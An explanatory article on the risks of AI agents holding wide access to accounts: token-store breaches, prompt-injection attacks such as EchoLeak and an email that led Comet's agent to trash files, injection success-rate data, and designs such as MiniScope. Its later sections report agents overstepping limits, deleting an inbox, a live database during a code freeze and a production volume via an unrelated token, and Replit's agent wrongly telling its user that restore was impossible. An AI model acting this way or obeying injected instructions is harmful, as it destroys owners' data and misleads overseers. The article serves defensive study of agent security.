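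Those old messages would be little help in resetting passwords, since reset links and codes soon expire. But an attacker could still learn from them where the owner has accounts, and might find passwords or keys that the owner never changed. Revoking a token therefore ends the agent's direct access, but the agent may still be able to reach more than it could before it was given the token.

### Why is misuse hard to notice?

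Someone who logs in to a mailbox with a stolen password often does so from an unfamiliar device or country, so the provider may warn the owner. An attacker who gives orders to the owner's agent leaves fewer signs. The requests come from the usual server with the usual token, and reading hundreds of messages overnight may be part of the agent's normal work. The service's log can show that the agent opened a file, but not whether the owner wanted it to.

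An agent can also act faster than its owner can step in. Columbus reports that when VentureBeat asked Muse to add a line to a Google spreadsheet, Muse finished in nine seconds. Muse gives its user a record of what it has done and plans to do, which would help an owner who checks it. But VentureBeat found no such record for a company whose employees connect Muse to their work accounts, and no way to send Muse's records to the company's security software.

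Companies can watch for new OAuth grants, but this misses an employee who gives Muse an API key, which creates no grant. Columbus recommends also checking the connected service's own log and its records of new keys. VentureBeat ran its test on a personal account, so the test didn't show whether a company's existing controls would have caught the agent.

Websites have a similar problem with Instinct, which uses a site as a person would and doesn't identify itself as an agent. Fingerprint describes an investor who asked Instinct to get him a table at a popular New York restaurant. The booking service Resy deactivated his account after Instinct contacted it hundreds of times an hour, but later restored the account. The number of requests made a genuine errand look like abuse, and an attacker who made only a few a day might have looked like an ordinary customer.

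Fingerprint's product labels Instinct a "bad" bot because the agent doesn't declare its identity, and the company stresses that most of its users are real customers. The label could help a site decide when to ask for further proof, but the site can't tell from it whether the owner or an attacker gave the order.

Attempts to open other accounts may be easier to spot. In the invented example, ten password resets within an hour would be unusual for almost any errand, and each would leave a message in the inbox. An attacker with read-only access can't delete those messages, but if the agent also has permission to delete mail, the attacker can remove them before the owner looks. A permission can make an attack harder to discover even if it doesn't let the agent reach anything new.

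### Didn't a stolen laptop or mailbox always give this much?

Much of this risk existed before agents. A thief with access to the owner's mailbox and drive could open the same twelve further accounts and services without any agent. Infostealers collected browser passwords long before they picked up OpenClaw's files. The agent doesn't create the links between accounts, and an agent connected only to a calendar gives an attacker much less than a stolen laptop would. It normally can't do more on a website than its owner could.

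An agent gives attackers another way into its owner's accounts. An attacker who can't get the owner's password may be able to exploit the agent's app, break into the company that runs it, or put hostile instructions in something the agent reads. If the agent works from a server, its tokens can also be used while the owner's laptop is off.

Combined access may also give malware permissions it doesn't have. macOS restricts what an ordinary program can do without the owner's approval, and the malware in Wardle's attack had no special permissions. But Muse was linked to the owner's phone, and the attacker could use that link after capturing Muse's token. Malware that already had full control of both the Mac and the phone would have gained much less from the flaw.

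An agent can also save an attacker work. A laptop thief has to find out which accounts matter and how to use each one. Someone who controls an agent can ask it in ordinary language to find unpaid invoices or list the owner's bank accounts, and its memory files may already contain the answers. None of these cases shows how much time this saves. The advantage may shrink as AI tools become common, because a capable thief could use another AI model to search a stolen mailbox.

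An agent sometimes gives an attacker less access than the owner's laptop would. OpenClaw's separate browser profile starts without the owner's logins, and Meta's credential store keeps the credentials for connected services away from the agent. How much an agent adds to an attacker's access depends a good deal on where it runs. Malware on the owner's computer could probably take much of what a local agent holds even if the agent weren't there. An agent on a company's server creates a second place from which someone can use the accounts, and locking the laptop doesn't protect that server.

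## What happened when attackers broke into services that store access for many users?

A company that runs agents on its own servers usually holds tokens for all of its users, often in one store. Anyone who breaks into that store may be able to use those users' accounts, even if the users made no mistake.

Arcade (2026), which sells software for connecting agents to other services, points out that companies build these stores mainly because agents need refresh tokens to work while their users are away. Long-lived tokens also save trouble, because integrations break and automated jobs fail when tokens expire often, according to Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer accounts.

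Many developers rely on another company to register an application with each service, renew its tokens and provide a way to revoke them. Composio does this for developers of agents, and claims in *Packaged proof* to manage more than a million connected accounts. A person who signs up for an agent may therefore have their tokens stored by a company they have never heard of.

*Always Use Protection* (Kuruganty, 7 April 2026) sets out Composio's case for this arrangement. Composio keeps the tokens in an encrypted vault and gives the agent only a reference number. When the agent needs to read a mailbox, Composio attaches the token, makes the request and returns the result.

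Keeping keys on users' own computers has problems too. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes tools that save long-term API keys as plain text, often in files that any account on the machine can read. They include official tools for Google Maps and for GitLab, a site for storing code. A specialist company can probably guard its servers better than most people guard their laptops, but one break-in at a token store can expose thousands of users, while a thief has to break into laptops one at a time.

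Encrypting stored tokens protects them if someone copies the database without the key. But the service has to decrypt each token to use it, so an attacker who controls the running service may be able to decrypt them too.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. Many companies connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of customers, possible sales and support requests.

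The attackers first used Salesloft's GitHub account, between March and June 2025. According to the company's update, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's environment on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connected services. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

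Google's threat-intelligence group and its security company Mandiant describe the attack in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. They first counted the records of each type, then ran queries, including one for up to 10,000 support cases.

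The attackers searched the exported data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores and analyses data. Larsen and colleagues believe the attackers mainly wanted credentials, which could open further accounts. They also deleted their export jobs, but this didn't affect the logs, so companies could still check what the attackers had taken.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Salesloft initially said the attack affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The investigators now advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce data was untouched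 but that Drift Email had exposed one of its mailboxes.

The mail tokens worked only for the accounts that customers had connected to Drift, so the attackers couldn't use them to read the rest of a company's mail. This limited the damage at each company, but Google's group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News reported that 22 had confirmed an impact. The true number is probably between these figures, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and some victims may not have come forward. CyberScoop named several security companies among those affected, including Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

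The attackers sent requests to Salesforce with their own programs. One identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests a tool for collecting data from one organisation after another. Larsen and colleagues don't report that the attackers manipulated the chat agent.

### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

In June 2025, the start-up Context.ai released AI Office Suite, in which agents helped people make documents, presentations and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for developers, signed up with a work account, although Vercel was not a Context.ai customer.

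The attack reached Vercel's customers in five steps.

1. Around February 2026, an infostealer called Lumma infected the computer of a Context.ai employee and took credentials from it.
2. In March, the attacker got into the AWS environment that ran AI Office Suite and took users' OAuth tokens.
3. The attacker used the Vercel employee's token to take over that person's Google Workspace account.
4. With the Google account, the attacker got into the employee's Vercel account.
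5. From there, the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems, where they listed and decrypted some customers' environment variables.

Environment variables are settings that an application needs to run, and they often include database passwords and API keys. Vercel's customers could mark a variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading it back. According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), this option was off by default. Vercel (2026) describes the stolen variables as ones that "decrypt to plaintext". Encryption didn't protect these variables because the attacker had reached systems that could decrypt them.

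The infected computer is the least certain part of the chain. Trend Micro, a security company, bases this claim on findings by Hudson Rock and CyberScoop, and adds that the employee had reportedly downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. In its *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai doesn't mention an employee's infected computer, but it confirms the break-in at AWS and says tokens were probably stolen.

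Trend Micro first published a different timeline, which dated the compromise to June 2024 and the move into the employee's Google account to late 2024 or early 2025. It marked that move as confirmed and said the attacker had about 22 months before discovery. On 21 April 2026, it changed the start to February 2026 and the duration to about two months, and said it had overstated how many customers the attack exposed. The original dates could not have been right for a token from AI Office Suite, because Context.ai had not yet released the product.

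Context.ai noticed the AWS break-in in March. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment. It didn't learn until April, after Vercel shared what it knew, that the attacker had probably taken tokens. The shutdown protected any tokens the attacker hadn't yet copied, but not those already copied.

Each company points to the other's part in the incident. Context.ai says that the Vercel employee granted "Allow All" permissions and that Vercel's Google settings appear to have permitted this. Vercel traces the attack to Context.ai's application, which it says had hundreds of users across many organisations. The two accounts are compatible. Vercel could have protected its own customers by blocking such a broad grant, but Context.ai's other users would still have had tokens in the store.

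Vercel hasn't published the number of affected customers. It first identified "a limited subset", then a small number of additional accounts. It also found signs of compromise in some other accounts, but concluded that those cases were separate. One customer reported that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel announced the incident, about a leaked API key. He said he had stored the key only at Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single unverified report. The report doesn't show that Vercel knew about the theft by then.

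Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026. Its improvements include "stronger defaults" for environment variables, and Arcade reports that new variables are now marked as sensitive unless the customer chooses otherwise. That should help customers who never notice the option, but they still have to replace any passwords and keys the attacker may have read.

### Composio, May 2026

On 21 May 2026, about six weeks after Kuruganty had recommended its vault, Composio disclosed a break-in. Composio (2026) describes an attacker who tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns generated by a language model, until one worked. It gives this sequence:

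1. The attacker gained a foothold in an internal agentic tool that monitored Composio's infrastructure and reported problems with its connectors, the programs that link it to other applications.
2. Through that tool, they got elevated access to the automated systems that repair connectors.
3. They registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox where Composio runs tools for its customers' agents.
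4. After gaining further privileges, they could run any code they wanted in the sandbox.

Composio hasn't explained whether the attacker misled the monitoring tool's language model or exploited an ordinary software flaw. NHI Mgmt Group, which studies the security of accounts used by software, argues that the main failure was "standing authority inside internal automation", not an AI system going rogue. This fits Composio's account. A tool that reports faults needs to see a lot, but an attacker shouldn't be able to use it to control the systems that repair those faults.

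Composio says the attacker first got in through the monitoring tool, whereas Kapoor (2026), in *The Composio Breach*, describes one compromised Gmail token as the key to everything else. Composio does report that the attacker used some employees' Gmail tokens to sign in to other internal systems through emailed links. But Composio's account of how the attacker got in is more reliable, because the company has access to its own systems' logs.

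Kapoor also counts "10,242 doors", a total that adds two different kinds of credential. The table separates them.

| What the attacker reached | Number | What Composio knows |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to users' GitHub accounts | 5,001 | The tokens leaked |
| Connections to other applications | 41, including 19 internal test accounts | The credentials leaked |
| API keys for Composio itself | 5,241 | The attacker probably had access to the cache that held them |

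The 5,042 leaked connections were about 0.3% of Composio's active connections, which implies a total of roughly 1.7 million. Because Composio rounded the percentage, the total could be anywhere from about 1.4 million to 2 million. As far as anyone knows, the attacker took only a small part of what Composio held, but Composio says it doesn't know the impact beyond the connections it listed.

An API key for Composio lets a customer's software send requests through the service, so one key could give an attacker access to more than one connected account. Sometimes the attacker could also use the key to get tokens, which Composio included in some of its replies. In April, Composio had stopped including tokens in replies about connections made through its own OAuth applications. For customers who used their own applications, a setting still determined whether the replies included tokens. After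 the break-in, Composio removed access tokens from these replies for everyone.

### Which tokens could Composio not revoke?

Composio revoked the tokens it could for about 100 applications. It also deleted every Composio API key created before late evening on 22 May, so customers' products stopped working until the customers installed new keys. It asked more than 50 other companies to look for exposed credentials on their side.

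Composio could not revoke most of the API keys that users had copied into it from other services. OAuth has a standard way for an application to ask a provider to cancel a token, but many services offer nothing similar for API keys, so users had to log in to each service and delete the key there. Composio found exceptions at a few companies, including Vercel and Cloudflare.

Some OAuth tokens also stayed valid. Google refused to revoke tokens when a company's administrator had approved the application for the organisation, or when someone had deleted or disabled the application's registration. In those cases, an administrator had to remove the application in Google's settings. Composio estimated the share of connections it could not revoke at under 5%. If that share applies to all 1.7 million connections, up to about 85,000 needed action from someone else.

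Kuruganty had told users they could revoke access from Composio's dashboard "instantly". During the incident, Composio warned that deleting a connection there did not necessarily invalidate the token at the provider. A thief could therefore still be able to use a stolen token without going through Composio, even after the user had deleted the connection.

Hyperagent runs agents and used Composio to connect them to outside services. According to Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026), Composio told the company on 21 May that a small number of its users' GitHub tokens had leaked. Two days later, Hyperagent found other unusual activity in its Composio account, and Composio could not rule out that more tokens had been exposed. Hyperagent then switched off all its Composio integrations.

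The possible exposure began at 06:00 UTC on 21 May, about two hours before the period in which Composio had advised customers to check their GitHub activity. Hyperagent checked that the OAuth tokens Composio had revoked no longer worked. But neither company could cancel the API keys users had entered for services such as Telegram, so users had to do it themselves.

### What did Composio change?

*Two questions every security review asks us* (O'Leary, September 2026) describes how Composio now stores credentials. Composio's list of posts presents several of these measures as part of its rebuild after the break-in.

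Composio now stores only hashes of its own API keys. It can check a key against its hash, but the hash can't be used as a key, so a thief who found a cache of hashes would get much less than the attacker probably got in May. Composio encrypts each project's OAuth tokens with a separate key, which Amazon's key-management service protects.

The sandbox has also changed, or at least O'Leary describes it in more detail. Each request runs in a container, a closed software environment that exists only for that request and keeps no credentials afterwards. If this works as described, an attacker who runs code in one container should find only the credential for that request. The design would help less against an attacker who controlled the system that assigns credentials to containers.

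Customers can also keep the encryption keys in their own cloud account. Composio then can't decrypt their credentials, and customers can make all of their credentials unusable by revoking one master key. Composio sets this up on request, so customers who don't ask for it still rely on keys that Composio manages.

Some of Composio's defaults still favour convenience over security. When a customer deletes a connected account, Composio stops using it at once but doesn't ask the provider to revoke the token unless the customer requests this. By default, Composio's logs also keep the full content of requests and replies for up to a year, so an attacker who got into them could read private messages without a token. O'Leary says an outside company tested the platform and confirmed the fixes for every critical and high-risk flaw it found. This is more reassuring than Composio's word alone, though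 the public page describes the test only briefly.

### Were these ordinary token thefts?

Arcade argues that AI was incidental to the Vercel attack. It compares the attack to one in 2022, when attackers stole GitHub tokens from Heroku, which hosts applications, and Travis CI, which tests code. Both companies held the tokens because their customers had connected GitHub accounts. The attackers used the tokens to download private code from dozens of organisations.

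| Incident | Access the tokens gave | Services joined by the store | Part played by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroku and Travis CI, 2022 | Code on GitHub | GitHub | None |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Mostly Salesforce records, and mail in a few accounts | Salesforce, Google mail and others | The store served a chat agent |
| Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 | "Allow All" permissions on the employee's Google account | Applications that users connected to their agents | The store served office agents |
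| Composio, 2026 | Mostly GitHub accounts | About 100 or more applications | The store served many companies' agents, and the attacker entered through an internal agentic tool |

In all four cases, attackers copied valid tokens from a company that held them for other people, which supports Arcade's view. None of the reports describes an attacker using a customer's agent or planting hostile instructions for it to read. Companies that don't sell agents can have the same problem if their software stores access to customers' accounts.

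The Composio theft also looks more like the Heroku case than the size of Composio's store would suggest, because about 99% of the leaked connections were to GitHub. Composio connected to far more services than Heroku or Travis CI did, but the attacker took very little from most of them. The number of services shows how much an attacker could have gained, but it is weaker evidence of the harm done in May.

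The Vercel case is different because of the permissions on a single token. Arcade points out that a product for sending mail, reading files and managing a calendar requests more access than one with a single purpose. If the employee had allowed Context.ai only to create new documents, the attacker would probably have found it much harder to take over the Google account. Nobody has published the exact permissions behind "Allow All", so it isn't clear which of them made the takeover possible.

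The Composio breach is also the only one of these cases in which an agent's own access may have helped the attacker get in. The attacker used an internal tool's connection to more powerful repair systems. This could happen with conventional monitoring software too. Composio has not explained how the attacker took control of the tool, so it is hard to tell how much the language model contributed.

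Attackers may have used AI in both 2026 incidents. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said he strongly suspected it because the attacker moved so quickly and knew Vercel so well. Composio gave similar reasons. Trend Micro cautions that the speed could have other explanations, since ordinary scripts can also search systems quickly.

Arcade has a commercial interest in its explanation because it sells a rival way of managing agents' tokens. It recommends giving each tool only the permissions it needs, which would have made the Vercel employee's token less useful to the attacker. But Arcade also stores users' tokens, and it admits that its design doesn't make its own systems invincible. Narrower permissions would not have prevented the theft of 5,001 GitHub tokens, since a user who had connected only GitHub could still have been a victim.

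## What happens when an agent with wide access is deceived or makes a mistake?

An agent can do serious harm even if nobody steals a credential. Someone may deceive it with a prompt injection, or it may make a mistake. Either way, the connected service receives a valid request from the usual software and carries it out.

The expected loss from an agent being deceived or making a mistake is roughly the chance of that happening multiplied by the damage it does. The agent's permissions limit the damage. A one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting the wrong thing hardly matters if the agent can only edit a shopping list, but it matters a lot if the agent runs a company's database. Some permissions also make failure more likely. Connecting a mailbox, for example, puts the user's email at risk and also lets strangers send messages to the agent.

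### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, has described the combination of abilities that lets an attacker steal data this way. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an agent is in danger when it has all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control
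- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data away

An attacker can steal private data by putting an instruction in untrusted content that the agent reads. The agent follows the instruction by fetching the data and sending it out. The theft requires the agent to be able to access private data, read untrusted content and send data out, so removing any one of these abilities prevents it.

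Ordinary assistant work combines all three. An agent that answers a customer's question using a file in the company's drive has to read a stranger's message, open a private document and send a reply. The concert errand involves the user's calendar, web pages that anyone could have written, and messages to friends. Permission to read and send mail from a single account is enough to combine all three.

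An agent's ability to send data out is the easiest part to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image or shows the user a link, because the web address can contain the stolen data. Removing an agent's permission to send email therefore may not stop it from leaking data.

Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in which this kind of attack affected AI products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google Bard. The makers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data left. That works when one company controls the whole product, but a user who connects tools from several makers can recreate the combination, and no single maker can fix it. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination altogether, which is sound but rules out much of what people want an assistant for.

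His rule covers only theft. An attacker can destroy data without a way to send it out, and an agent can delete data by mistake without any attacker.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office suite. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could get confidential data from it by sending an employee a single e-mail. The attack, which Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct from the researchers' reports, works like this:

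1. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking business message that contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files, and retrieves the attacker's message along with confidential material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts some of the confidential material into the web address of an image in its answer.
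4. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the data in it, to the attacker.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything, and the answer doesn't mention the e-mail that caused the leak. For the attack to work, the researchers had to bypass a filter for hostile instructions, a filter that removed links, and a list of sites from which the program could load images.

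Copilot's permission to read was enough to make the leak possible, even though it couldn't send mail. It could read every message and file that the employee could. An assistant that answers questions about someone's work needs much of this access, but it doesn't need to load outside images and can often do without strangers' messages. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside messages apart from internal files. They say Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some situations, and they acknowledge that these restrictions may cause Copilot to miss relevant information.

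EchoLeak was a demonstration on a real product. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it on 11 June, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of its kind, but the basic method was older. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended variant of an attack that had already appeared in a dozen products.

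### The e-mail that deleted files

Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that can work in the user's Gmail and Google Drive. In December 2025, the security company Straiker showed that an e-mail could lead the agent to delete files. *From Inbox to Wipeout* (Rousseau, 2025) describes the demonstration, in which the user had connected both services and the agent could move, rename and delete files. The user asked it to check the mailbox and complete any recent organising tasks. One message, which looked like a polite note from a colleague, asked for some tidying that included deleting files. The agent moved real files to the trash without asking for confirmation.

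This was also a demonstration, with no reported victims. The Hacker News (2025) describes the technique as wiping a user's entire Drive, but Rousseau describes a more limited deletion. The message targeted loose files and certain file types, which went to the trash, where an owner can normally restore them. Rousseau also suggests that the polite tone and numbered steps made the agent more likely to comply. This is plausible, but the account gives no success rates for different wordings, and Straiker sells protection against such attacks.

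The harm was possible because the agent had permission to delete files. It could have done most of the job without that permission, since organising a drive mostly means moving and renaming files.

The attack is also hard to recognise, because the user had told the agent to carry out tasks from the mailbox and a real colleague could have sent the same message. To refuse the message, the agent needed to know who was allowed to give orders about the drive. Training a model to recognise hostile text may not help much if the only thing wrong with the text is who sent it.

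### How often does prompt injection work now?

Companies that make models report test results in documents called system cards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison from the system card for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. The test behind the comparison gives the attacker up to 15 attempts.

| Model | Attacks that succeed within 15 attempts |
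|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a test from the security company Gray Swan, attacks succeeded on a single attempt 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. It also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios run by Anthropic. If these scenarios are a fair sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, because a test of that size can easily miss a rare failure.

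OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after this comparison. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resists 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for the model before it. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a drop by a factor of about 18.

The attacks that matter for an agent that reads mail are those hidden in the content it processes, and they succeed more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks sent directly through chat and 3.77% of those in content it processed.

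OpenAI's results may be somewhat optimistic because it both trains and tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI model that writes attacks. OpenAI says this training made GPT-5.6 highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks, but a person or a different program might find other attacks that work. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 3.77% in OpenAI's own test and 20.0% in Gray Swan's, partly because Gray Swan's figure is for 15 attempts. Astra's 0.21% therefore can't be directly compared with Opus 5's 0.2%.

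Gray Swan is a separate company, but it works closely with the laboratories whose models it tests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who report on a large public prompt injection competition, include staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and British and American government institutes.

Attackers can usually try again, and older results show how much this helps them. In late 2025, attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

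1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, probably because almost every attempt failed in some scenarios, while in others an attempt soon succeeded. The average can therefore be low even if an agent is easy to deceive in a few tasks.

The success rate of injection attacks also depends on the kind of access the agent is using. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it controlled a screen, VentureBeat reports, the first attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. Added safeguards reduced the 78.6% only to 57.1%. Anthropic reports that Opus 5, a much newer model, made its largest gains over Opus 4.8 in resisting injection across coding, screen control and browsing.

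Buyers can't make this comparison for every model. VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents after Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026. Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of access, OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.5, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models.

### Three deletions that nobody ordered

Summer Yue works at Meta on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she connected the AI agent OpenClaw to her e-mail and told it to confirm before acting. Fortune (2026) quotes her describing "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of e-mails and that Yue tried several times to stop it remotely before having to intervene in person.

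Yue had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. She thought the size of her inbox might have caused the problem, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. When a long job fills the context window, the software compresses earlier text to make room, and an instruction to wait for confirmation can get lost. The agent was able to delete mail because it already had permission, but it only needed to read mail until Yue approved a deletion.

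In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, an online service whose agent builds and runs applications. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, but the agent deleted his production database, the live one with real data. It then told him that he couldn't restore the earlier version. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself, and in posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin confirmed that the restore function had worked. A user who believed the agent might not have tried to restore the data.

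The agent could delete the data because it had permission to change the live database during development work, which could have used a separate test database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that this "should never be possible". Replit then began separating test and live databases automatically, which suggests that the agent's work didn't depend on the wider access.

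In the third case, an AI agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane) is the founder's first-hand account of how it happened.

1. A coding agent, the program Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, which is a copy of the system for testing.
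2. It found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. With one request, it deleted the volume that held the production database. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so they disappeared too.

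Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The next day, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the companies reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

The task required neither the token nor the deletion. Nobody had connected the agent to the production database, but it could read a file containing a token that gave access to the database. This is the kind of indirect reach described earlier, but here the agent, not an attacker, used it.

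Crane and Railway disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says users could already limit a token to one project, or to one environment within it, but concedes that "the path of least resistance" led to a broader one. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected the live database. But Crane needed to manage domains, possibly for the live service, and Railway doesn't mention a token for domain changes alone, so a narrower token for the live project might still have allowed the deletion.

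Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which the agent lists the rules it broke and says it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Like Instinct's description of its own storage, the confession is weak evidence. The sequence of actions is better established because Railway confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume.

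All three owners had given instructions that should have prevented the deletions. Yue had asked the agent to confirm before acting, Lemkin had declared a freeze, and PocketOS had safety rules in its project settings. But these instructions were only text for the agents to follow, and the agents still had permission to delete.

### Will better models solve this?

Better models have already made deception much less likely. Suppose an agent meets 50 hidden attacks as strong as those in OpenAI's test, each with an independent chance of success. GPT-5.6 Sol would have about an 85% chance of falling for at least one, and GPT-6 Astra would have about a 10% chance. An owner who switched from Sol to Astra would be much safer without changing any permissions.

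Models may be making fewer harmful mistakes too. OpenAI says that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data, use more access than it should or get around controls in realistic work environments. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI cautions that a model that hasn't been seen to fail isn't necessarily reliable in every setting.

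Crane expected AI companies to tell him that he should have used a better model, but he says he was already using Anthropic's flagship, with explicit safety rules, when he lost the database. His case shows that an owner can follow the usual advice and still suffer a serious loss. One case can't show how often this happens, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

A 10% chance is also large when many people run the same agent. If 1,000 owners each faced those 50 attacks, about 100 would have at least one failure. Some security products claim to stop 95% of attacks, which Willison considers "very much a failing grade" because attackers can vary their wording endlessly. The newest models do far better than 95% on a single attempt, but attackers can still keep trying. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely solved, according to The Decoder.

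Human assistants also fall for convincing messages, so expecting agents never to do so is a demanding standard. However, thousands of agents running one model share its weaknesses, whereas two people may react differently to the same message. An attacker who finds wording that works can use it on all of those agents until the model's maker responds.

Some of the improvement comes from the software around the model. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked in a browser, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. Microsoft likewise fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, without customers having to act. So a lower failure rate doesn't always show that a model can safely handle wide access by itself.

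Owners may also respond to a more reliable model by giving it more freedom. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has made auto mode the default for its coding agent on several paid plans. In this mode, the agent asks the user for approval less often. That default may be reasonable if failures are rare enough. But if a model is ten times less likely to fail and its owner lets it put ten times as much at risk, the expected loss stays the same.

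A better model also doesn't reduce the damage when it fails. Lemkin and Crane got their data back because usable copies still existed. With the same permissions and no copies, a newer model that made the same mistake would have destroyed just as much. A 0.2% failure rate may be acceptable for an agent that can only move files to the trash, since the owner can restore them. It is harder to accept for an agent that can send confidential files to strangers, because nobody can reliably get them back.

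## Which designs keep an agent useful with less access?

Taking access away limits the damage an agent can do, but it can also leave tasks unfinished, make the software wrongly refuse actions, slow the work, and require the user to answer questions.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits several common frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build agents. By default, these frameworks limit which tools an agent has but don't check whether each use of a tool is authorized. An agent with a tool for sending mail can then send any message to anyone.

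### Working out the permissions for each task

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a program that sits between an agent and the user's accounts. The agent starts with no permissions, and each request goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends MiniScope a plan that lists the operations it wants to carry out.
2. MiniScope finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers the plan.
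3. If the user hasn't granted those scopes yet, MiniScope asks. The user can allow them once, for the current session or permanently, or refuse.
4. The agent receives a session token, which only MiniScope accepts.
5. MiniScope checks every request the agent makes. If the granted scopes cover it, MiniScope attaches the user's real credential and passes the request to the service.

To find the smallest set, MiniScope uses the lists that services publish of the operations each scope allows. Let *c*ᵥ be the number of operations that scope *v* allows, and let *x*ᵥ be 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. MiniScope minimises

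Σ *c*ᵥ*x*ᵥ,

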